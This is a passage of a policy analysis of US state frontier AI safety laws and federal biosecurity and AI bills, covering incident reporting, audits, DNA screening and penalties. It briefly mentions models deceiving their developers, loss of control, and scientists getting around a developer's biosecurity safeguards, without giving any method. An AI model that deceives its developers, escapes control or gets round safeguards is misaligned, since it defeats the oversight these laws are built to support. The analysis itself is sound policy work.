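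The definition also excludes information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for any general-purpose model trained on broad data. This exclusion could matter a lot in a biological case, because most of what a beginner needs is already somewhere in the scientific literature. A model's contribution may lie in finding the right papers, putting the steps in order and explaining why an experiment failed. A developer could argue that the exclusion applies because every fact was public, and a prosecutor could answer that no public source presented those facts in a substantially similar form. The committee's example supports the prosecutor, but no court has yet had to decide the question.

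### What SB 53 requires

Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have the heaviest duties. Each must publish a framework describing how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, uses outside assessors, and protects its model weights. It must follow the framework and review it every year. Within 30 days of making a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification.

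Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. A smaller developer's report needs little more than contact details, the languages the model handles and its intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the results. About every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from models they use internally.

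A developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, a loss of control that injures somebody, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

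These reports are exempt from public records requests. The office may pass them to the legislature, and from January 1, 2027 it must publish a yearly summary that names no company. These rules protect trade secrets and may encourage candor, but officials and the company would usually know of an incident before the public did. In Birkland's account, an event gets its political force when officials and the public learn of it at the same time.

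Employees who work on critical safety risks can report a specific and substantial danger to the Attorney General or to federal authorities without retaliation. This protection is broader than the rest of the law because it covers dangers from any of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those below the computing threshold. Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only against large developers. A smaller frontier developer that failed to report an incident would break the law but face no civil penalty under that section.

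### New York

In June 2025, while SB 53 was still in committee, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores. To support the bill, the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* quoted OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat and was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices.

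The June text was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. Like SB 1047, it used the term "critical harm", which the New York State Senate defined as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Creating or using a CBRN weapon was one of two ways such harm could occur. Large developers could not deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to National Law Review. They also needed safeguards and a written safety protocol, and had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). Penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

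Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to decide on the June bill. After California enacted its law, she opened negotiations with a proposal that City & State New York (2025) described as "nearly verbatim" SB 53. The sponsors won back a few stronger provisions. In December Hochul signed the bill on the understanding that legislators would replace its contents in the new year, a common New York procedure called a chapter amendment. The replacement passed the Assembly on March 11, 2026, and she signed it on March 27, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

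The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repealed the June text and adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. This lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to more than 50, which made the law slightly broader. But the bill also removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and reduced the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The new version has no whistleblower section.

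The provisions the sponsors kept mostly concern reporting speed and administration. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened, compared with 15 days in California. Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, call this requirement a marked departure from the California law. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will receive the reports and can make rules. Large developers must register with the office, disclose their main owners and pay its running costs. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

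### Illinois

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follows California's law in its definition of catastrophic risk and its whistleblower protections, and New York's in its 72-hour deadline and penalties. Registration, incident reporting and whistleblower protection begin on January 1, 2027. The duty to publish a framework and the yearly audits begin a year later.

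Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including its own framework. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. An auditor could catch a company that skipped the biological tests it had promised. The law does not require those tests to be adequate, however, so a company could pass by following a weak framework.

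| Text | Casualties required | Release of a dangerous model | Yearly check | Incident report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | "Mass casualties" | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Independent audit from 2026 | 72 hours | 10%, then 30%, of training compute cost |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 text | 100 or more | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Developer's own review | 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million |
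| SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 | No rule | Developer's own review | 15 days | $1 million |
| RAISE Act as amended (2026) | More than 50 | No rule | Developer's own review | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | More than 50 | No rule | Independent audit from 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |

Lawmakers quoted by Capitol News Illinois (2026) estimated that the three states make up about 40 percent of the US AI market. Few developers would build a separate model for the rest of the country, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the states have in effect set a national standard. Congress could end that standard by preempting the state laws.

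### Disclosure and mitigation

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, set out the main objection to this standard in late 2025, when some in Congress were considering SB 53 as a model for federal law. The group pointed out that SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it discovers in a model already on sale. The law also sets no minimum for the framework, so a developer could lawfully publish one stating that it does almost nothing about biological weapons because it considers the risk unimportant.

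SB 53 is a little stronger than this suggests, because a developer that promises safeguards in its framework must apply them or face a penalty, and most large developers have made such promises. But a developer can drop a promise by publishing a revised framework with a justification, and the state cannot reject the justification. The group also wanted independent checks on compliance, a way for an agency to update the rules, and legal authority for the government to act in an emergency. It quoted Newsom as admitting that SB 53 "does a little, not enough".

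Supporters of the law reply that disclosure has to come first because nobody yet knows what a good safety standard would contain. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supported SB 53 in a letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted. Anthropic contrasted disclosure with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts" (SB 1047). It also argued that competition could tempt companies to cut back their safety work and disclose less about it, and that a legal duty to publish would stop a careful company from losing ground to a careless one. Anthropic already did most of what the bill required, so the law would burden it less than rivals that did not, but its argument about competition could still be right.

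The governor's experts used the history of tobacco to support disclosure. Cigarette companies knew that smoking caused cancer and concealed it, and AI developers likewise know more about their models than anyone outside. If developers must publish their assessments and report incidents, legislators can base later rules on evidence. But the experts also concluded from the tobacco case that "Transparency alone is insufficient", a line that Americans for Responsible Innovation soon quoted. They wanted independent verification too, and SB 53 lost its audit requirement less than three months after their report appeared.

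The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations, by contrast, told the committee that a $1 million fine was excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and that a company might not have all the facts within 15 days. They also repeated Newsom's point about size, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model. The legislature partly conceded this last point in the law's findings, acknowledging that models from smaller companies may one day pose a catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

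The dispute depends largely on whether a legislature can describe adequate mitigation before technical standards exist. SB 1047 and the June version of the RAISE Act tried to do this with the general terms "reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk", which courts have long applied to other dangerous products. That approach avoids fixing a technical rule in law, but a developer cannot be sure in advance what will satisfy a court. This uncertainty is the strongest argument for requiring disclosure first. The argument is much weaker when a company's own tests have already found a serious danger, because a law can require the company to address that danger without a detailed standard. Illinois has since met the demand for verification, but none of the three laws requires a developer to act on what it finds. All three leave duties under other law in place, so victims could still sue for negligence.

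### What a state could change quickly

Americans for Responsible Innovation conceded that SB 53's faults matter less in a state law than they would in a federal one, because state legislatures pass hundreds of bills a year and can easily return to a subject. The quick spread of SB 53's definition supports this. California enacted it in September 2025, New York's governor had agreed to it by December, and Illinois had it in law by July 2026, all without an incident to prompt them. Democrats controlled the governor's office and both chambers in each state.

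The fastest change would come from New York's office, which can add reporting and publication requirements by regulation, without a vote by legislators. The statute specifically mentions information after a critical safety incident, so the office could, for example, tell developers what to disclose about an attacker's use of a model. It could not use this power to order a model off the market. California has no equivalent, since legislators replaced the Attorney General's rulemaking power with yearly advice from the Department of Technology, first due by January 1, 2027. The advice must cover which models and developers the law applies to, but it need not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so the 50-person threshold will stay unless legislators change it themselves.

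Amendments to numbers and dates come next. With a line or two for each change, a legislature could lower the casualty threshold, shorten California's 15 days to 72 hours, raise the fines, or bring forward the Illinois audits. California could also restore what it cut in September 2025, including audits, the $10 million penalty and the reporting of incidents that hurt nobody. This last change would be a particularly fitting response to a near-miss, and SB 1047 and the earlier versions of SB 53 already contain the drafting. A California bill can take effect at once if two-thirds of each house agree. New York's governor can waive the usual three-day wait before a vote.

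A duty to withhold or withdraw a dangerous model would be harder to enact. Both legislatures have already passed such a duty, California's in SB 1047 and New York's in the June version of the RAISE Act, but each governor refused it under pressure from an industry that would certainly object again. An incident would weaken that objection, and Newsom, who cannot run for a third term, leaves office in January 2027. Someone would also have to judge whether a model's biological risk is unreasonable. California never created the board that SB 1047 proposed, and New York's office will only be starting work when the state's law takes effect.

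The timing of an incident could matter as much as the drafting of the bills. New York's legislature usually finishes in June and California's by mid-September, so an incident in October would come after both sessions had ended. Unless a governor called a special session, amendments would wait until January, and the companies would have three months to argue for a milder version.

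## Federal biosecurity bills that touch AI, 2023 to 2026

While states were writing rules for AI developers, members of Congress introduced a separate group of bills on biotechnology and biological weapons. Most would have federal agencies study a risk, write voluntary standards or organize data. The strictest, from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would regulate companies that sell synthetic DNA. None would impose requirements on companies for developing AI models, although AI companies have endorsed several.

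The bills address a wide gap in the law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, the Federal Select Agent Program is the only federal biosafety and biosecurity regime with enforceable legal penalties, and it covers only certain agents and toxins. No federal statute gives an agency broad authority over AI. The July version of the briefing listed five bills. Congress could pass all of them, and they overlap less than Legis1 (2026), a political news service, implied by calling them "competing". The November version cites three of them as ideas for the next Congress and also mentions leaving the subject to the executive branch.

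The table lists the main bills. NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards.

| Bill | What it would do | Who would have new duties | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act (2023) | Assess how AI could aid biological and chemical threats | Health department | Committee; lapsed January 2025 |
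| S. 4363, Engineering Biology Readiness Act | Add engineering biology to a regular threat assessment | Federal agencies | Introduction |
| H.R. 7058, Foreign Adversary AI Risk Assessment and Diplomacy Act | Assess risks from rival countries' AI | Federal agencies | Committee approval, March 26, 2026 |
| S. 3952 | Create AI standards and evaluation tools | NIST | Introduction |
| S. 4069, AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act | Make biological data usable by AI models | NIST; some federally funded researchers | Introduction |
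| S. 4770, Web of Biological Data Act | Give researchers one entry point to biological data | Energy Department | Introduction, June 11, 2026 |
| H.R. 8981, SCALE Biology Act | Fund research on biological measurement | NIST | Introduction, May 21, 2026 |
| H.R. 3029, Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act | Develop voluntary screening standards | NIST | House passage, July 2026 |
| S. 3741, Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act | Require screening of DNA orders and customers | Sellers of synthetic DNA and synthesis machines | Senate Commerce Committee |

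### Studies and assessments

The oldest of these bills, the Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act, dates from July 2023. Senators Edward Markey, a Democrat, and Ted Budd, a Republican, wanted the Department of Health and Human Services to assess whether AI could help someone develop dangerous pathogens or chemical and biological weapons. The bill went to the Senate health committee and lapsed when that Congress ended. In February 2025 the same committee received S. 501, on preparing the public health system for AI threats. Legilist's bill-tracking page *Chemical and biological weapons* shows no action on it since.

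The executive branch already has to write an assessment of biological threats every two years. S. 4363 would require the next one to cover engineering biology, which means redesigning cells to perform chosen functions. The assessment would also have to address how to modernize the government's biosafety and biosecurity rules.

H.R. 7058 won a committee vote 45–0, according to Legilist. Its title suggests that it concerns AI in rival countries, so it would do little against an American developer whose model had helped an attacker.

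Studies seldom meet much opposition, because they cost little and impose no duties on private parties. Congress can also use them to put off a decision, as it did in 1996 over bomb-making instructions. After an incident, advocates could hardly argue that another report would have prevented it. An assessment that agencies had already finished would be more useful, because it could provide evidence for a stronger bill.

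### Standards and data

S. 3952 is closest in subject to the state laws. It would have NIST establish standards and evaluation tools for AI, and the Congressional Research Service cites it as a proposal to guard against unintended use of AI in developing chemical, biological, radiological and other threats. According to Legis1's summary, the bill puts promoting innovation ahead of reducing risk. The tools could still matter later, because Congress could require an existing NIST test much faster than it could commission a new one.

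Three other bills deal with biological data and measurement. All three follow recommendations from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), an advisory body that Congress created.

S. 4069 would have NIST set standards for making biological data ready for AI models. According to NSCEB's *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act of 2026*, some federally funded research would also have to meet minimum requirements. Those requirements would bind researchers, but they concern the condition of the data rather than the danger of the work.

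The Web of Biological Data Act has sponsors from both parties in each chamber: Senators Todd Young, Mike Rounds, Alex Padilla and Andy Kim, and Representatives Matt Van Epps and Jake Auchincloss. It would direct the Secretary of Energy to create a single point of access to high-quality data, especially data the government owns or pays for. In its August newsletter, NSCEB (2026) said researchers could then spend less time preparing data and more time training models and "designing novel biological functions". Ripon Advance's *Young unveils bipartisan Web of Biological Data Act* (2026) quotes Young arguing that the bill would also protect American data from the Chinese Communist Party.

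The SCALE Biology Act would establish a NIST research program on measurement in engineering biology. The bill's sponsors are two Democrats, Representatives April McClain Delaney and Zoe Lofgren, and two Republicans, Representative Jay Obernolte and Delegate James Moylan of Guam (NSCEB newsletter, June 2026).

The main purpose of these three bills is to keep American biotechnology ahead of China's. Their effect on biological weapons is uncertain. Better data could help scientists recognize a new pathogen or design a vaccine sooner, but could also make models better at the tasks that worry biosecurity specialists.

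H.R. 3029, the *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, has gone furthest. Representatives Andrea Salinas, a Democrat, and Rich McCormick, a Republican, introduced it in April 2025, and it went to the House science committee. The floor text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) directs NIST to test and improve screening methods and to convene a consortium of companies, universities, nonprofit groups and customers, but it would not require anyone to screen. NIST would report to Congress within 18 months of the consortium's first meeting, and could spend $5 million a year on the work from 2027 through 2031. AI appears once, in a clause on the risks of engineering biology.

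The House passed the bill in July 2026 under a procedure that requires a two-thirds vote, so leaders reserve it for measures with wide support. The bill reached the Senate on July 21, according to BillTrack50. Brian Babin, chairman of the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, welcomed the vote. The committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation* listed improving biosecurity "without new federal mandates" among the bill's merits. The lack of new mandates probably explains much of the bill's progress.

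### Duties on DNA suppliers

Senators Cotton, a Republican, and Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on January 29, 2026. The bill covers anyone who makes and sells synthetic DNA or RNA to people in the United States, or who sells them machines for making it, so foreign companies with American customers would have to comply. Sellers would compare orders with a government list of dangerous sequences and check that each customer was genuine. A shared system would help them notice when someone had split a dangerous order among several companies.

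The Secretary of Commerce would have one year to issue the rules and would have to review them at least every two years. Auditors would check compliance, partly by placing test orders at random intervals. A seller that failed would have a grace period to correct the fault. After that, the Attorney General could sue, and a court could order the seller to stop the violation or pay up to $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for an organization. People who receive federal funds could buy only from sellers that complied.

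The bill would also give the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy 90 days to review all federal biosecurity and biosafety powers and plan how to improve them, and another 90 days to start carrying out the plan. In *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026) give this review more attention than the screening rules. They argue that the government has spent half a century patching problems as they arose, and that some measures would not have prevented the incidents that led to them. That is true of the laws that followed the anthrax letters, if the FBI was right about who sent them.

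S. 3741 does not contain the words "artificial intelligence", and it would bind an AI company only as it would bind anyone else. A company that sold DNA or synthesis machines would have to screen, and one that received federal funds and ordered DNA for experiments would have to use a compliant seller. The bill would not require a company to prevent, record or report its model explaining how to assemble a virus. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that working scientists had got around its biosecurity safeguards, though it did not say that they meant harm. The bill would not have required Anthropic to make that report.

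The bill's text is nearly complete, with definitions, deadlines, penalties and a responsible department. Committee staff could fix its few drafting errors in minutes, including a reference to a grace period in a subparagraph that does not exist. More importantly, the bill does not explicitly require records of orders to be kept. A sponsor would probably add that requirement after an attack, because investigators would want to trace the DNA to whoever bought it.

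Several of the companies that S. 3741 would regulate have endorsed it. Senator Tom Cotton's office lists Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks as endorsers in *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026). Large suppliers already pay to screen voluntarily, and rivals that don't screen can undercut them. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the political momentum behind screening to industry support, bipartisan agreement on national security and a series of biosecurity incidents. She also warns of gridlock in Congress and of regulatory capture, in which the regulated companies come to control the rules.

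Other members have also proposed mandates. The Securing Gene Synthesis Act would make screening compulsory too, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. House members of both parties introduced H.R. 10197, on DNA synthesis security, on August 31, 2026. It went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)*. Neither that committee nor Senate Commerce has sent a screening mandate to the floor. Cotton chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, but that gives him no control over Senate Commerce's schedule.

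The White House acted without Congress on November 5, 2026, issuing a national screening policy that takes full effect in October 2027. Recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy DNA and synthesis machines only from certified suppliers or lose their funding. Those suppliers must keep records for at least eight years. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security group, points out that privately funded laboratories and individuals can still buy from anyone. The group wants the sponsors of S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 to merge their bills and pass the result early in the next Congress.

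The policy could hinder them by making the problem look solved, as the executive measures of 2014 did after the laboratory accidents. It could also help them, because it gives NIST the job of maintaining a list of dangerous sequences and testing the screening systems. Once NIST has done that work, Congress could extend the policy to every buyer in a short bill, much as it used the 1996 list of pathogens in October 2001. The new policy puts no clear duty on AI developers either. The Congressional Research Service notes that responsibility falls on suppliers and their customers, and that a separate White House policy of July 2026 on high-risk research does not apply to purely computational work unless it involves an "entity of concern", such as a country of concern.

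### The commission and the search for a vehicle

NSCEB has done much of the work that Kingdon assigned to policy entrepreneurs. Its members include senators, representatives and outside experts, and Young is its chairman. In April 2025 it published a report with 49 recommendations, which its staff then helped turn into bills. In 2026 it also began publishing discussion drafts for proposals that had no sponsor yet. By August 1, members of Congress had introduced 32 separate bipartisan bills based on its recommendations, and 26 provisions reflecting them had become law, according to NSCEB.

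That is an unusually good record, but most of the bills concern subjects such as factories, research data and the biotechnology workforce. The commission's biosecurity proposals have moved more slowly and become milder. In August 2025, Axios reported that the commission wanted a new Commerce Department body to carry out safety evaluations and standardize best practices. S. 3741, which the commission endorses, gives rulemaking to the existing department and leaves the question of whether the government needs a new body to the White House review. This fits what Kingdon called softening up, since the sponsors kept the aim and postponed its most disruptive part.

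Young planned from the start to attach the commission's proposals to larger bills. Axios described a package of four, covering access to biological data for training AI, a catalog of genomes found on federal land, biosecurity measures, and a network of laboratories that researchers could operate remotely. Young and Padilla filed the data proposal as an amendment to the annual defense bill, and Young and Kim did the same with the laboratory network. Axios thought the package had better prospects than most technology bills because it had bipartisan support and could be attached to must-pass legislation.

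The data proposal evidently did not pass that way, since Young and Padilla introduced it as a separate bill ten months later. In the summer of 2026, the House and Senate Armed Services Committees both put biotechnology provisions into their next defense bills. The July newsletter from NSCEB (2026) highlights prizes for military biotechnology, money for biomanufacturing, a review of military product specifications and a briefing on shelf-stable blood, but none of the bills in the table.

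The choice is typical of defense bills. A prize competition run by the Pentagon is within their usual scope and has few opponents, but a screening mandate that the Commerce Department would enforce against private companies falls under another committee, whose chairman could object. A biological incident might persuade the chairman to allow it, and the defense bill already has so many biotechnology provisions that one more would at least look normal.

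The sponsors have little time left in this Congress. In September, members of the House biotechnology caucus named AI-enabled gene synthesis as a priority but said they would not push new legislation before the end of the year, according to Legis1 (2026). The commission's legal authority expires on December 31, 2026, according to its September newsletter (NSCEB, 2026). The current Congress ends three days later, and sponsors will then have to reintroduce any bill still pending, without the commission and its staff to promote it.

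### What the AI companies support

On June 4, 2026, the heads of the largest AI developers signed an open letter asking legislators to make DNA screening mandatory. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, along with executives of DNA companies, former security officials and biologists. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI, also signed. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a policy group that helped organize the letter, reproduces the text in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

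The signatories argued that AI systems now outperform PhD virologists on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own specialties. They conceded that the evidence on present threats was "genuinely mixed", but saw a real possibility that lack of knowledge would become a much weaker barrier to biological weapons. They said screening made sense whatever one believed about AI, because scientists had known for more than twenty years how to rebuild viruses from strands of DNA. They also asked for record-keeping, urged Congress to act "this session", and suggested that states consider their own rules. Later that month, Senator Jon Ossoff quoted the letter when he wrote to the director of the White House science office (Senator Ossoff's office, 2026).

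The letter contains no request for rules on AI developers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *Fortune* that the executives wanted safeguards against a threat that "their own technology has helped create".

OpenAI had already backed the Cotton-Klobuchar bill in a post that NSCEB publicized. On September 15 a company spokesperson announced support for the Web of Biological Data Act, the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act and the SCALE Biology Act. According to Reuters' *OpenAI soutient les projets de loi présentés au Congrès américain concernant l'IA* (2026), OpenAI said these bills would help prevent AI models from accelerating the threat of biological weapons. That description is generous, because the bills would mostly supply better data and measurements, which an AI company has commercial reasons to want. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs endorsed the same three bills,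 along with S. 3741 and a bill to catalog genomes on public land, but as part of a broader plan for biology.

A charitable reading is that the companies support the safeguards most likely to work. Someone with a design for a virus still has to make it, and another person can intervene when the DNA is ordered. A screening rule applies whichever model the attacker used, including a downloaded one stripped of its safeguards, and it also applies if the attacker used no AI. Few duties that Congress could place on OpenAI or Anthropic would cover either case.

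Less charitably, the companies may prefer rules that fall on somebody else. A screening law would cost them almost nothing, and it might also shift blame away from them after an attack. If the law made DNA sellers responsible for catching dangerous orders, people would first ask why the seller had missed this one, and they might pay less attention to the model's part in the attack. In Birkland's terms, the companies would have helped to settle the explanation for the attack before it happened.

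The DNA sellers' support weakens this argument, since they can hardly be victims of a scheme they endorsed. The AI companies' requests elsewhere also weaken it. In the same month as the letter, Anthropic published a policy framework that, as the Congressional Research Service summarizes it, would require frontier developers to test their models, reduce catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to a government agency.

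In September, the week before it endorsed the biology bills, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. The rules would include independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation before a model's release. The spokesperson who announced the biology endorsements also backed a provision of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on frontier models, that would require leading AI companies to use independent assessors. These rules would apply to OpenAI itself, which suggests that it did not want only to regulate others.

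It is still reasonable to be suspicious of how selectively OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI supports all of S. 3741, including its deadlines and penalties for DNA sellers, but only one provision of the FRONTIER Act. That provision covers outside assessment, which does not by itself stop a company from releasing a model that the assessors consider dangerous. OpenAI's broader request included evaluation before release, but Congress would still have to decide who could refuse permission, on what evidence, and with what penalty for ignoring the refusal. Supporting a general principle commits a company to less than supporting a finished text, so OpenAI's position will be easier to judge when a bill that settles those details is close to a vote.

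## Federal frontier AI bills up to July 2026

Another series of federal texts, which began with an executive order in 2023, would regulate AI developers directly, unlike the biosecurity bills. The first bill covered almost only CBRN and cyber risks. By July 2026 the leading bill provided for a regulator, licensed inspectors and a power to suspend a model, but CBRN weapons were only one of the harms it listed.

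| Text | How it refers to CBRN weapons | Who would test or assess models | Power to stop a model | Highest civil penalty | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023, revoked January 2025) | Help for non-experts | Developers, reporting to government | None | None | None |
| S. 5616 (December 2024, lapsed January 2025) | Tests limited to CBRN and cyber risks | Developers, using a government test | Ban on release after a review | $1 million a day | None stated |
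| S. 2938 (September 2025) | "Weaponization" only | Energy Department | Only if a developer refuses to take part | No maximum; at least $1 million a day | None stated |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Help that is not publicly available | Licensed private verifiers | None | $1 million a day | Overrides laws on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | Help that is not publicly available | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest developers | Emergency orders of 45 and 90 days | $10 million a day | Overrides laws on disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date |

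### The 2023 executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, introducing the term "dual-use foundation model" for a large general-purpose model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the order's text in the Federal Register, gives three examples of such tasks. The first is substantially lowering the barrier for "non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire, or use" CBRN weapons. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to prevent that use.

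Companies developing these models had to report their safety test results to the government. Until NIST issued guidance on testing, they had to include any results on whether a model made it easier for non-state groups to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. The reporting duty initially applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a figure that later bills copied. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. None of the federal bills in the table kept this lower threshold, which partly addressed Newsom's later objection about small specialized models.

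The order also told the Department of Homeland Security to study how AI could help someone make CBRN weapons and to recommend rules. It required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened their orders, much as the White House policy of November 2026 does.

The reporting rules did not let officials stop a release, and the order lasted less than 15 months. President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. In June 2026 he signed his own order, which lets developers voluntarily give agencies early access to advanced models but does not require a license or approval before release. A later president could withdraw that order just as quickly, which is one reason supporters of regulation want a statute.

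### A review office for CBRN risks

Senator Mitt Romney, a Republican, introduced S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, on December 19, 2024, with another Republican, two Democrats and an independent. The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed Under Secretary with a background in national security.

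Romney and his cosponsors let the office require developers to test for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, but no others. Its staff had to include experts in biotechnology and physics as well as AI, and agencies such as the Department of Energy and the National Security Agency had to lend it employees.

The office would have had a year to design an evaluation for developers to run before releasing a model. It would first have set a baseline, a person's ability to create one of these threats without access to a frontier model. The evaluation would then have measured how much the new model raised the risk above that baseline. That increase is essentially the marginal risk that California's expert group later told legislators to focus on.

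Developers would have sent their results to the Under Secretary, who could have opened a review of up to 90 days. If the review found "insufficiently mitigated" CBRN or cyber risks to national security, the Under Secretary could have prohibited the model's release. The developer could have asked for another review or appealed to the Secretary of Commerce. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison.

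The bill banned the release of a model that the Under Secretary had already prohibited, but it did not expressly require a developer to wait for a review to finish. The department would probably have needed a regulation to prevent a company from releasing a model during the review.

S. 5616 would also have set cybersecurity standards for developers, required owners of very large data centers to report them, and made sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing check their foreign customers. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee and lapsed 15 days later, when that Congress ended. Romney was retiring, so the bill also lost its main sponsor.

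### Mandatory testing at the Energy Department

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on September 29, 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. The bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing program for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. Nobody could release such a system without complying. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

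S. 2938 makes testing a condition of release but sets no standard that a system must meet. The department would give each developer a formal report on the risks it found and recommend ways to reduce them. A developer that cooperated fully and received a report of serious risks could still release its system. On this point the bill is weaker than S. 5616, though its fines are larger.

Hawley and Blumenthal said the program was meant to gather evidence. Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing. The Secretary would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, up to nationalization. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

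S. 2938 does not name CBRN weapons. Its list of incidents to test for includes loss of control, deception by an AI system, damage to labor markets, and "a risk of weaponization" by a foreign adversary, a terrorist organization or another adversary of the US government. Testers would almost certainly look at biological weapons under that last heading, though it is less clear whether a lone American attacker counts as an adversary of the government. The bill's choice of the Energy Department matters more than its wording, because the department's laboratories maintain the country's nuclear weapons and can run classified tests that a private company could not.

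### The Great American AI Act draft

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a federal AI bill that overrode state laws. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, reports that he eventually persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. Trahan wrote that she decided to support the bill because of the announced hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. In Kingdon's terms, a change in the problem stream had made a deal possible, but the change concerned cybersecurity rather than biology.

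On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act to collect comments (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them. Much of the 269-page draft covered jobs, education, cybersecurity and research.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill, takes its rules for frontier developers largely from California. It would require developers with revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. Frontier developers would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The draft would also write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office in the Commerce Department, into law. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section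 Summary*, it would authorize $100 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2029.

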